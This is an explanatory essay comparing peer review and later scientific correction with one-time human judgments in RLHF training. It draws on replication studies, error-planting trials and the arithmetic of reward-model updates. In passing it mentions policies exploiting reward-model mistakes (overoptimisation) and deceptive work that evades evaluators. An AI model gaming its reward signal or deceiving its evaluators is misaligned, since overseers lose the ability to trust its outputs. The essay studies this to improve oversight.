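# One-time reward judgments in AI training and the slow correction of errors in science

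## Peer review as a precedent for AI feedback, and the argument against it

In peer review, scientific journals ask other researchers to judge a manuscript before publication. Training from human feedback also relies on judgment: people judge what an AI model produces, and an algorithm changes the model to produce more of what they preferred. Some AI researchers cite peer review as a reason for confidence in this kind of training, since scientists have long judged one another's work and science has advanced. The objection is that a published paper faces years of further testing after review, whereas a training algorithm updates the model using whatever judgment is available at the time.

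Suppose a team gives a food supplement to forty people, measures twenty aspects of memory, and reports the one that improved. At the usual statistical threshold, luck alone would produce about one apparent success in twenty measures, but two referees miss this and recommend publication. Other laboratories try the supplement and find no improvement. Six years after publication, a larger trial refutes the claim.

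Suppose someone gives the same data to an AI model, which writes two answers. One confidently reports the improvement, and the other warns that it is probably chance. A rater who does not see the statistical problem prefers the confident answer. That evening, the developer's training run uses this choice and thousands of others to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Confident answers become slightly more likely, and no one has arranged for the rater to reconsider the choice in six years.

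### What a journal referee does

An editor decides whether a manuscript merits review, then sends it to a few researchers, often two or three, who work on related questions. Each referee reads it alone, usually without pay, and writes a report on whether the methods suit the question, the data support the conclusions, and the work adds to what the field already knows. The report ends with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject, and the editor makes the decision. Referees seldom repeat an experiment, and many never see the raw data, so they judge the work as the manuscript describes it.

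Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, write that peer review aims to support scientific integrity, correct errors and make decisions about what to publish and fund more democratic. They add that researchers have never agreed on a definition of a good review, so it is hard to say when one has succeeded. Evaluation typically takes several months, and a paper that is repeatedly rejected and revised may take years to appear.

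Although review is slow, an editor still decides whether to accept a paper based on what the referees know at the time. Post-publication correction covers everything that exposes or removes errors afterwards. Other scientists may attempt a replication, testing the claim again with new data. They may also reanalyse the old data, publish criticism, or try to build on the result and fail. The journal may print a correction notice or retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it. According to Aczel and colleagues, the constructive part of scientific disagreement happens mostly after publication, when anyone can examine the rival theories and their evidence.

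### How a model learns from feedback

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them, and then optimise the language model against the second model's scores.

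The model in training, called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing outputs from inputs, writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM, in which the competing responses came from different models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The preference label records that choice, but not whether the name, the caution or the greater length decided it. If the name decided it, the label will be right only for as long as Ramaphosa holds the office.

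People cannot read every output that a training run generates, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, which scores new outputs in the rater's place. The usual way of turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

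The probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is about 73% with a lead of one point and about 95% with a lead of three; with equal scores, each response has a probability of one half. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. The labels can therefore show which of two responses raters favour, but not whether either is good. A referee can reject two bad papers, but a rater who must choose between two bad analyses of the supplement data has to mark one as better.

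The policy then writes new outputs, and the reward model scores how good each one is. This score is called the reward signal. In each update, the training algorithm uses the scores to change the policy's weights in the direction, called the gradient, that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a policy trained hard to score well can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference labels.

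InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this method for training models to follow instructions, used only about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes, so its reward model graded many outputs that no rater had seen. The rater who preferred the confident supplement analysis therefore also influences the scores of other confident analyses.

From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, then tests it and either releases it or trains further. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns them into reward signals, computes new weights, tests that nothing has got markedly worse,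 and releases the result. This feedback comes from the company's interpretation of ordinary users' behaviour, so it differs considerably from an expert's review of a manuscript, but the case shows that feedback can change a working product on the day people give it.

No single reaction has much effect in such a system. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and need large batches of data to see progress. Averaging over a large batch reduces random errors, which differ from one judge to the next, but not the systematic errors that judges share. If most raters mistake a lucky result for a real one, hiring more of them will only reinforce that error in the reward model.

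Some training uses no raters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method in which a verification function replaces the reward model, and the policy receives a reward only when the function confirms that its response is correct. In mathematics, the function may compare the final answer with the known solution. For code, it may run unit tests, which check whether the software returns the right result for given inputs. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training, suited to domains where a program can check the answer, and reserves preference training for qualities that people recognise but cannot easily measure.

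Automatic checks still depend partly on human judgment, because someone had to decide in advance what the tests would cover. But a program can run those tests on any number of outputs, and neither fatigue nor good prose affects the results. The comparison with peer review matters most for questions that have no such check, such as whether a research plan is promising or whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

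### The case for the precedent

The general argument from precedent is that science has progressed through researchers judging one another's work, so expert judgment must be good enough to guide research. On this view, if it can guide human scientists, it can also guide AI systems that produce similar work.

The fullest version of the argument comes from Jan Leike, who was working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues from the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and shoppers can compare telephones they could never build. His example from research is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The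 committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviews of three hours each take twelve. Raters at OpenAI, judging much simpler material, agreed with one another 70% to 80% of the time.

The disparity in effort is striking, but the 77% agreement rate needs careful interpretation. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, because both would reject most papers. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as the two referees of the supplement paper were.

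Leike has another argument that does not depend on conference statistics. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would be stuck too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. This seems correct, but it establishes only that a research community must be able to recognise good work eventually. It leaves open how long recognition takes and how much testing comes first.

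In the same essay, Leike acknowledges that academic research is notoriously difficult to evaluate and that conference papers may not advance knowledge. He warns that work designed to deceive may be far harder to judge than honest work. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation remains for someone who gets no feedback from the real world, such as a reviewer who must approve a program without running it. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he still expected people to be able to read and understand the work of an automated researcher of human ability, since it would fall within their own expertise. He also reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success. He suggested, among other things, having models replicate their most interesting findings many times, which relies less on the first judgment and more on later checks.

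### The counter-argument in five steps

People who reject peer review as a precedent for AI feedback can accept that science works and that experts can judge research. They dispute which part of science deserves the credit. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes science as a way of turning fallible individuals' contributions into reliable knowledge through organised cooperation, criticism and correction. He proposes that institutions for AI researchers treat publication as a provisional judgment and distinguish a claim's current standing from the fact that it was published. If science already works in roughly this way, its record is the result of the whole process, and the referee's verdict is one early part of that process.

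1. A single review is a weak filter: referees pass many flawed papers and turn away some sound ones.
2. Later scrutiny does much of the work of making the scientific record reliable.
3. A training update rests on the judgment available when the algorithm makes it.
4. Nothing in ordinary training plays the part of later scrutiny.
5. So the record of science does not show that one-time judgments suffice for training AI systems.

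The claims about science can be tested. Researchers can measure how many errors referees catch, for example by planting some in a manuscript, and count how often published findings replicate. Either claim could be wrong, or could hold in psychology but not in physics. If single reviews turned out to filter out errors well, peer review would regain most of its force as a precedent for AI feedback, regardless of what happened after publication.

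The premise that a reward depends on the judgment available when it is given is conceptual. An algorithm cannot compute an update from a verdict nobody has reached. This is as true of unit tests as of preference labels, because a test covers only what its writer thought to check. A developer can still delay the reward. Waiting six years for the larger trial before rewarding either analysis of the supplement data would also mean acting on the judgment available at the time, but that judgment would be much better.

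Most of the dispute will probably be over the claim that ordinary training has no later scrutiny. Whether that is true depends partly on what developers do and partly on what should count as later scrutiny. Cursor's tests before each release can stop a bad checkpoint from reaching users, but they do not revisit the rewards that produced it. Someone who counts any later check as scrutiny will think the claim plainly false, while someone who requires a later verdict to revisit the original judgment and its effects on the model will find it much more plausible.

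Science has relied on both one-time judgments and slow correction, so its success does not show that either would work alone, just as recovery after taking two drugs together does not show that one would have been enough. One-time judgments may still be adequate for training on many tasks, but showing this requires other evidence. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) go further for alignment research, arguing that it lacks the safe feedback loops that have let scientists correct their errors of judgment through iteration.

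AI training could add something like post-publication correction in several ways. Retrospective relabelling changes the label or reward attached to a past output once better information exists, and the developer then trains on the new version. Outcome-based feedback waits to see what an output led to, such as whether the supplement helped anyone, and computes the reward from that. A developer can also try to get the later verdict early by asking a judge to predict it or by simulating the output's consequences. Simulation replaces foresight feedback, given before anyone knows the consequences, with hindsight feedback, given after the judge has seen them. A developer who discovers a bad update can try to undo it by rollback to an earlier checkpoint or by unlearning, which alters the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

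## How science finds errors after publication, and how slowly

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary manuscript contains, so an editor cannot tell from the reports how many the referees missed. To measure this, some medical journals have added known errors to a paper, sent it out for review, and counted how many the referees mentioned.

### What referees catch

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training during the study, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence,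 reviewed ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Two experiments from 1998 found that peer reviewers missed most of the flaws deliberately put into a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some were not told who wrote the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Those who replied mentioned two weaknesses on average, and neither condition made a difference. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors for a journal of emergency medicine. The roughly 200 reviewers who sent back reports missed two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

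Counts like these probably make referees look worse than they are. One reviewer of a planted BMJ paper wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had seemed unpublishable, so the report listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. That report gives an editor enough information to reject the paper, but the reviewer is credited with finding only three flaws.

This excuses only the reviewers who recommended rejection. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which means that something other than chance helped decide which patients got which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

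Journals also use more than one referee. Suppose each of three referees independently has a 30% chance of catching any given error. Together they would catch about 66% of errors (1 − 0.7³). Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are easier to see than others and referees tend to find the same ones.

Referees also disagree about overall quality. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Averaging over more referees helps. By a standard formula, the average ratings of two separate panels of k referees should correlate at

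0.34k / (1 + 0.34(k − 1)),

which comes to 0.61 for panels of three. That is a measure of agreement only.

The 77% agreement between committees that Leike cites comes from the second of two experiments at NeurIPS. In the first, in 2014, the organisers gave 166 submissions to two committees, which disagreed about roughly 26% of them. The second, in 2021, covered 882 submissions. The disagreement is larger as a share of accepted papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of the submissions and the two disagree about 23%, each accepts 11.5% of all submissions against the other's verdict, which is nearly half of the papers it accepts.

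In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence re-examined the 2014 submissions. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations for accepted papers, but did for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of influence and a worse measure of truth, but the result fits the planted-error trials. Both suggest that review stops some bad work, but that acceptance is weak evidence that a particular paper is right. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and machine learning, and a referee who checks a mathematical proof line by line may do much better.

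### Repeating the study

Planted errors show what referees notice, but not how often published claims are wrong. The most direct way to find out is to run the study again. Researchers usually attempt a replication because a result surprises them or their own work depends on it. They get the original materials if they can, and try to collect more data than the first team did.

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a much more systematic attempt. Its SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

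In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly selected papers to replicate, but they could only repeat studies for which they had a willing team and enough money. From 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Before starting, each team had its plan reviewed by other researchers and registered its design, so it could not search the data afterwards for a measure that happened to work.

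Of the 164 papers, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. Where a team tested several claims from one paper, these percentages count each claim as a fraction of a paper. If each claim is counted separately instead, 151 of the 274 replicated, or 55.1%. Economics had the lowest rate by paper, 42.5%, and education the highest, 63.1%, but the education figure is based on only 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

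The effects were also smaller in the replications. The researchers expressed most of them as a correlation, r, and the median r was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The square of r is the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, so a typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original study and about 1% in the replication.

Selection can produce this pattern without anyone cheating. The original papers had a median sample size of 206, at which a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study can reach significance only by overestimating it, and a rough calculation gives such a study about a 30% chance of reaching significance. If journals publish only the significant results, readers see inflated effects, even though a referee may find nothing wrong with any one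 paper. Tyner and colleagues found signs of this selection in a subsample of 200 papers, where about 90% of the results were significant.

Some of the failed replications may have missed real effects that are smaller than the original papers claimed. The median replication had a sample of 545. A sample that size would almost certainly detect an effect as large as the typical original, but its chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10 is about 65%.

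Researchers also have no agreed test of whether a replication has succeeded. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen, and the success rates ran from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favours the original claim because the data that first supported it are counted again. They also warn that a single replication does not prove a claim right or wrong, since both studies may share a faulty measure. If practice raised scores on the memory test in the supplement trial, and the supplement group had practised more, a faithful replication would repeat the mistake.

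All these papers had passed review, but the 49% doesn't measure how well the referees filtered submissions, because nobody replicated the papers that the same journals rejected. If only 20% of the rejected papers would have replicated, the referees did a good deal of filtering, and if 45% would have, they did almost none. The SCORE result shows that many claims pass review without being solid, which is enough for the counter-argument, but it doesn't show how much worse the literature would be without review.

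The delay is easier to measure, because the papers came out between 2009 and 2018 and the replication results came out in April 2026. Readers waited between about seven and seventeen years to learn whether the claims had replicated. Without DARPA's funding, many of the claims would have been tested later or never.

### Checking the analysis

Reanalysis is cheaper than replication because the data already exist. It usually begins when a reader finds a number that looks wrong or suspects that the conclusion depends on one debatable choice. The reader asks for the data and code, reruns the analysis, and compares the results. If the data are online, the reanalysis can take an afternoon.

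In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers from the SCORE sample and could get the authors' data for only 24%. For some others, they rebuilt the dataset from its original sources, such as census records. They then repeated the published analysis for 143 papers. The results matched exactly for 53.6% of these and at least approximately for 73.5%. They counted a result as an approximate match if it was within 15% of the published figure, or within 0.05 for a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect.

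The Center for Open Science reports that researchers could reproduce the results of 91% of papers at least approximately when both data and code were available, compared with 38% when they had to reconstruct the data. Some of the failures may come from a vague description of the method rather than a mistake in the result. Miske and colleagues mention coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as causes of results that nobody can reproduce. A referee who sees only the manuscript is unlikely to spot these errors.

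An analysis can also reproduce exactly but depend on a choice that another competent researcher would have made differently. In the supplement trial, for example, researchers could disagree about whether to leave out people who missed a dose or whether to adjust for age. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested how much such choices matter. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts separately reanalysed the original data to answer the original question, and other researchers judged whether their methods were appropriate.

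The exact size of an effect often depended on who did the analysis. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original paper to within 0.05 on the scale of Cohen's d, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations. With a margin four times as wide, 57% did. The conclusions held up better, with 74% of the reanalyses supporting the original one, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

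Neither kind of reanalysis changes a paper by itself, so the analyst has to publish the result or persuade the journal to print a correction. Even if the reanalysis takes only days, it may be years before anyone acts on it.

### Building on a result, and arguing with it

Scientists find many errors by accident, when they try to use another group's method in a new experiment and it does not work. They first suspect their own equipment or competence, and begin to doubt the paper only after several attempts or a conversation with another group that had the same trouble. Finding errors this way needs no special funding, and it mostly tests the results that people want to use. But most of these failures are recorded only in laboratory notebooks, because a group that gives up on a method usually moves on to another one without publishing the failure.

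Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collect well-known examples from machine learning to support their proposal that the field's conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. One is Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, published in 2014. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet until Raff and Farris did so in a 2023 paper. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than sixteen prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

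People publish criticism when they believe they can show what is wrong and think it worth the trouble. Some criticism comes quickly. In 2022 a paper on a technique meant to protect the privacy of training data won an award at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues argued the same year that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative and that its proof relied on an assumption stronger than the result being proved. Other criticism took longer. In 2018 *Nature* published a paper on artificial neural networks that seemed to develop the same navigation signals as mammalian brains, and the work disputing it appeared from 2022 onwards.

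Criticism changes the record only if people read it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs that fool a classifier) that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had been tested against a badly tuned rival. He said so on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field would not value the publication.

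According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the large machine-learning conferences generally cannot correct or withdraw a paper as a journal can, because they have no editorial board with power over accepted papers and leave corrections to the authors. This weakness matters because the same field would have to judge automated AI research. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partly anecdotal, though their description of the conferences' rules does not depend on the anecdotes. They also have a stake in the proposal, since they wrote several of the refutations on their list.

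### A formula from the early days of RLHF

One of their examples comes from the research that produced modern training from human feedback. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. The paper included a formula for a simpler technique called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

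Selecting the best answer changes which outputs the user is likely to see, and researchers want to know by how much. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The 2020 paper gave it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the logarithm is the natural one.

To derive the formula, we can rank all possible answers from worst to best according to the reward model and place them on a line from 0 to 1, scaled so that a single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n answers tends to land near the top, with probability density n·u^(n−1) at position u. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected answers, and the integral gives the formula above.

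The derivation assumes that the line is continuous, so that two of the n answers never coincide. A language model has a finite list of possible answers, and some may be very likely. Take a model that gives only two answers, each half the time. With n = 2, the selected answer is the better one with probability 3/4, and the true divergence is

0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13.

The formula gives 0.19. With n = 16 it gives 1.84, although the true value for this model cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The formula should be nearly right for long answers, where any exact wording is very unlikely. In general, it gives an upper bound on how far the selected outputs are from the model's ordinary ones.

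Schaeffer and colleagues credit the correction to Mroueh (2024) and to Beirami and colleagues (2025), so the formula was treated as an equality for about four years. During that time, other researchers used it to study overoptimisation, in which a policy's reward score keeps rising while the quality of its work stops improving or declines. If the formula overstated the divergence in those experiments, it placed the best-of-n results too far along the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the right calculation would change the original findings.

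The effect may well be negligible, but the case is useful because the error was so easy to check. Checking it required no laboratory or new data, and the two-answer example above takes a few minutes with a calculator. Referees and several later groups of researchers saw the formula, but it seems none of them had a reason to doubt it.

### Retraction, and the citations that continue

Retraction is the most formal kind of correction, and it needs the most steps. It starts when someone complains or the authors report the mistake themselves. The journal asks for an explanation and may refer the case to the authors' university, which can hold its own inquiry. If the editors then decide that readers should no longer rely on the paper, they publish a notice and mark the online version as retracted. The notice can damage the authors' careers, so they have a reason to contest it.

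Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted articles, mostly in biomedicine, and found an average of about 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was about 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and about 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but part of the difference arises because the study missed recent articles that would be retracted slowly. A paper from 2010, for example, could enter a study finished in 2012 only if its journal had retracted it within two years.

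These averages are also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. In an earlier analysis of the same articles, the same three researchers attributed about two-thirds of the retractions to misconduct, in which they included plagiarism and duplicate publication. A paper like the supplement study, in which honest people misread a lucky result, will normally stay in the literature with no notice attached. The journal has no obvious reason to withdraw it, since its authors did what they reported.

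Even a retracted paper can keep its influence. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, looked at about 13,000 passages in which biomedical articles cited a paper after its retraction. Only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others may have cited a detail that the retraction did not affect, or come from articles that were already in press when the paper was retracted, but such cases are unlikely to account for most of them.

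Failed replications have a similarly weak effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tracked citations of papers that large replication projects had tested in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of a failed finding mentioned the failure. Reviewers may be more lenient towards interesting results, which could explain the gap. If so, one-time judgments let through the errors that are later cited most.

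Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied citations of four prominent psychology findings that large, multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations declined slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited the original study did not cite the replication. The researchers looked at only four cases, but they chose ones where correction should have been easy, because the new evidence was well known and far outweighed the old.

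### How many errors survive

A toy calculation shows how weak checks can add up to a strong one, and when they do not. The numbers are invented, except that the figure for review is close to what Schroter and colleagues measured for one referee. Suppose that review catches a share r of all errors, and that each of k later checks catches a share c of whatever is left. The share that survives everything is

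(1 − r)(1 − c)^k.

With r = 30%, c = 20% and k = 5, the share of errors that remain is 0.7 × 0.8⁵, or about 23%. Of every 100 errors, the referees catch 30 and the five later checks together catch about 47, although each check is less likely than the review to catch a given error.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so the fifth check is as likely to catch an error that the first four missed as any other error. Suppose instead that half of the 70 published errors are of a kind that no check can detect, such as a flaw in a questionnaire that everyone in the field uses. The first check still finds 14 errors, or 20% of the total, but all 14 are among the 35 detectable ones. Five such checks find nearly all of those 35 and none of the others. If the checks overlap completely, the next four find only the same 14 errors as the first.

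The checks may also never happen. If only one paper in ten receives all five and the others receive none, the average is close to what it would be with no later scrutiny.

| Invented case | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Five independent checks on every paper | 23 |
| Half of the published errors invisible to every check | 38 |
| All five checks find the same errors | 56 |
| Five independent checks on one paper in ten | 65 |
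| Review only | 70 |

Real science probably has something of all these cases. The Center for Open Science reports that the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related to one another, which is evidence for independence. A claim that passes a reanalysis may still fail a replication, so doing both is more useful than doing one of them twice. But Tyner and colleagues warn that a replication can repeat the faults of the original design.

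How often the checks happen seems to matter more. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, estimated that about 1% of articles in psychology journals were replications. Failed attempts to reuse a result and private reanalyses are more common, though nobody can count them, and they correct the record only when somebody reports them.

### Whether science corrects itself

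Some researchers who study science doubt that it reliably corrects its errors. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argues that a field's credibility can fall over time as well as rise. If nobody tries to replicate a false claim, it goes unchallenged. If the people who try share the original researchers' biases, they may confirm the claim and make the field more confident in it. Vazire and Holcombe (2022), in *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?*, want each field to show evidence that it corrects itself, such as open data and a habit of critical appraisal, rather than assume that science does so by nature.

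By that standard, the fields in SCORE did badly between 2009 and 2018, when three-quarters of the papers came without usable data. They may have improved since, because many journals now require authors to share data and code, and some check the results before publication.

The criticism shows that some errors may never come to light unless someone looks for them. It could also weaken the argument against the precedent, because a defender of peer review might say that if science works despite such patchy later correction, the referees must deserve the credit. The planted-error trials make that hard to believe. A better explanation is that experienced researchers do not believe everything they read. They wait for a second result before building on the first, which limits the harm a false claim does. When SCORE asked people to predict which claims would replicate, they were right about three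 times in four.

Tyner and colleagues similarly argue that whether any one study replicated matters little in the long run, because a field comes to rely on evidence that accumulates over many studies. Most papers never become part of anything important. Other groups will run experiments that bear on the ones that do, which gives an error more chances to cause trouble that somebody notices. But attention doesn't guarantee that an error will be found, as Doc2Vec and the KL formula show, and the citation studies suggest that a popular claim can survive for years after it has been refuted.

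Later scrutiny plausibly catches many of the errors in results that many people use and test in different ways, but the evidence does not support this claim for the average published paper. Even for widely used results, correction often takes years, and it depends on someone having the data, a reason to look, and a place to publish what they find.

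## What a single judgment fixes in training

The third premise of the counter-argument is that a training update depends on the judgment available at the time of the update. That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how much any one judgment matters. A developer could reply that training uses tens of thousands of labels, so one rater's mistake about the supplement data will average out. To see how far this reply holds, we can follow that rater's label through the training of the reward model and then of the policy.

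### From one label to the weights

Before the label arrives, the reward model already gives each of the two supplement analyses a score. The training algorithm measures how badly those scores predicted the rater's choice. This measure is called the loss, and for one label it is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two analyses had equal scores, 0.05 if the confident analysis was three points ahead, and 3.05 if it was three points behind.

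The algorithm then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Writing Δ for the preferred response's lead, the gradient is

gradient of loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (gradient of r_preferred − gradient of r_rejected).

A small step in the opposite direction raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one. The step is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the reward model had given to the other choice. This factor is 0.95 when the preferred response was three points behind and 0.05 when it was three points ahead, so a surprising label gets about twenty times the weight of an expected one. The update is the same whether the label is surprising because the rater noticed something new or because the rater made a mistake.

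Even a surprising label moves the weights very little. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using each one once. Every update combined 600 comparisons and used a learning rate of 0.00001, which with their optimiser is roughly the furthest any one weight moves in an update. A single label supplies one six-hundredth of the evidence about which way to move each weight.

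The label affects more than the score of the supplement analysis because training on it adjusts weights that the reward model also uses to score other outputs. Suppose one weight adds to the score of any answer with a confident tone. The rater's label raises that weight slightly, and with it the scores of confident answers about sleep, vaccines or software. Labels from other raters who prefer confident answers raise it too, so the small effects add up.

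### From the score to the policy

The policy now writes an output y in response to a prompt x, and the reward model scores it. In the plainest version of policy-gradient training, the algorithm then makes the step

change in weights = η × (score − baseline) × gradient of log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that output, η is a small step size, and the baseline is a typical score for the prompt, such as the average over several outputs. The update makes an output more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Developers usually use a refined version, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy.

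Suppose a policy can give only the confident or the cautious analysis, starts out giving each half the time, and has a single weight that sets the odds between them. If the confident analysis scores 1.1 points higher and the learning rate η is 0.01, an average step raises its probability from 50% to 50.07%. With no penalty for straying from the starting model, the probability reaches 95% after about 2,300 average steps, without a rater looking at anything in the meantime.

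### What averaging removes

The developer's reply is right about random errors. If five raters judge the same pair and each independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

Developers often pay for just one label per pair, so the averaging has to happen inside the reward model, across many pairs with similar features. Suppose the cautious analysis is always better, but 25% of labels on such pairs say the opposite because of random slips. Training settles where the pulls from the two groups of labels balance:

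0.75 × (1 − σ(Δ)) = 0.25 × σ(Δ).

This gives σ(Δ) = 0.75, so the cautious analysis scores higher by Δ = log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. The wrong labels have reduced the gap, but the reward model still scores the right answer higher.

Experiments support this up to a point. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and added random noise that reversed 33.6% of its labels. The benefit of extra data still followed the same trend, though the fit was slightly looser. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels at random in a public preference dataset. When about 16% of labels were wrong, a small reward model's average lead of preferred over rejected responses fell by half. For a larger model, this happened at about 33%. Reversing 10% of labels reduced the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watches only accuracy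 may not notice the harm that random errors do.

Now suppose the errors are systematic because a confident tone misleads 60% of raters. The right answer's lead is now log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, so the reward model prefers the wrong one. More labels only make that estimate more precise. With 100 labels on such pairs, the standard error of the lead is about 0.2, so the reward model has a small chance of getting the order right by luck. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.02, and there is almost no chance of that.

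| Raters per pair | Wrong majority if each rater independently errs 25% of the time | Wrong majority if the same feature misleads 60% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 85% |
| 101 | below 0.0001% | 98% |

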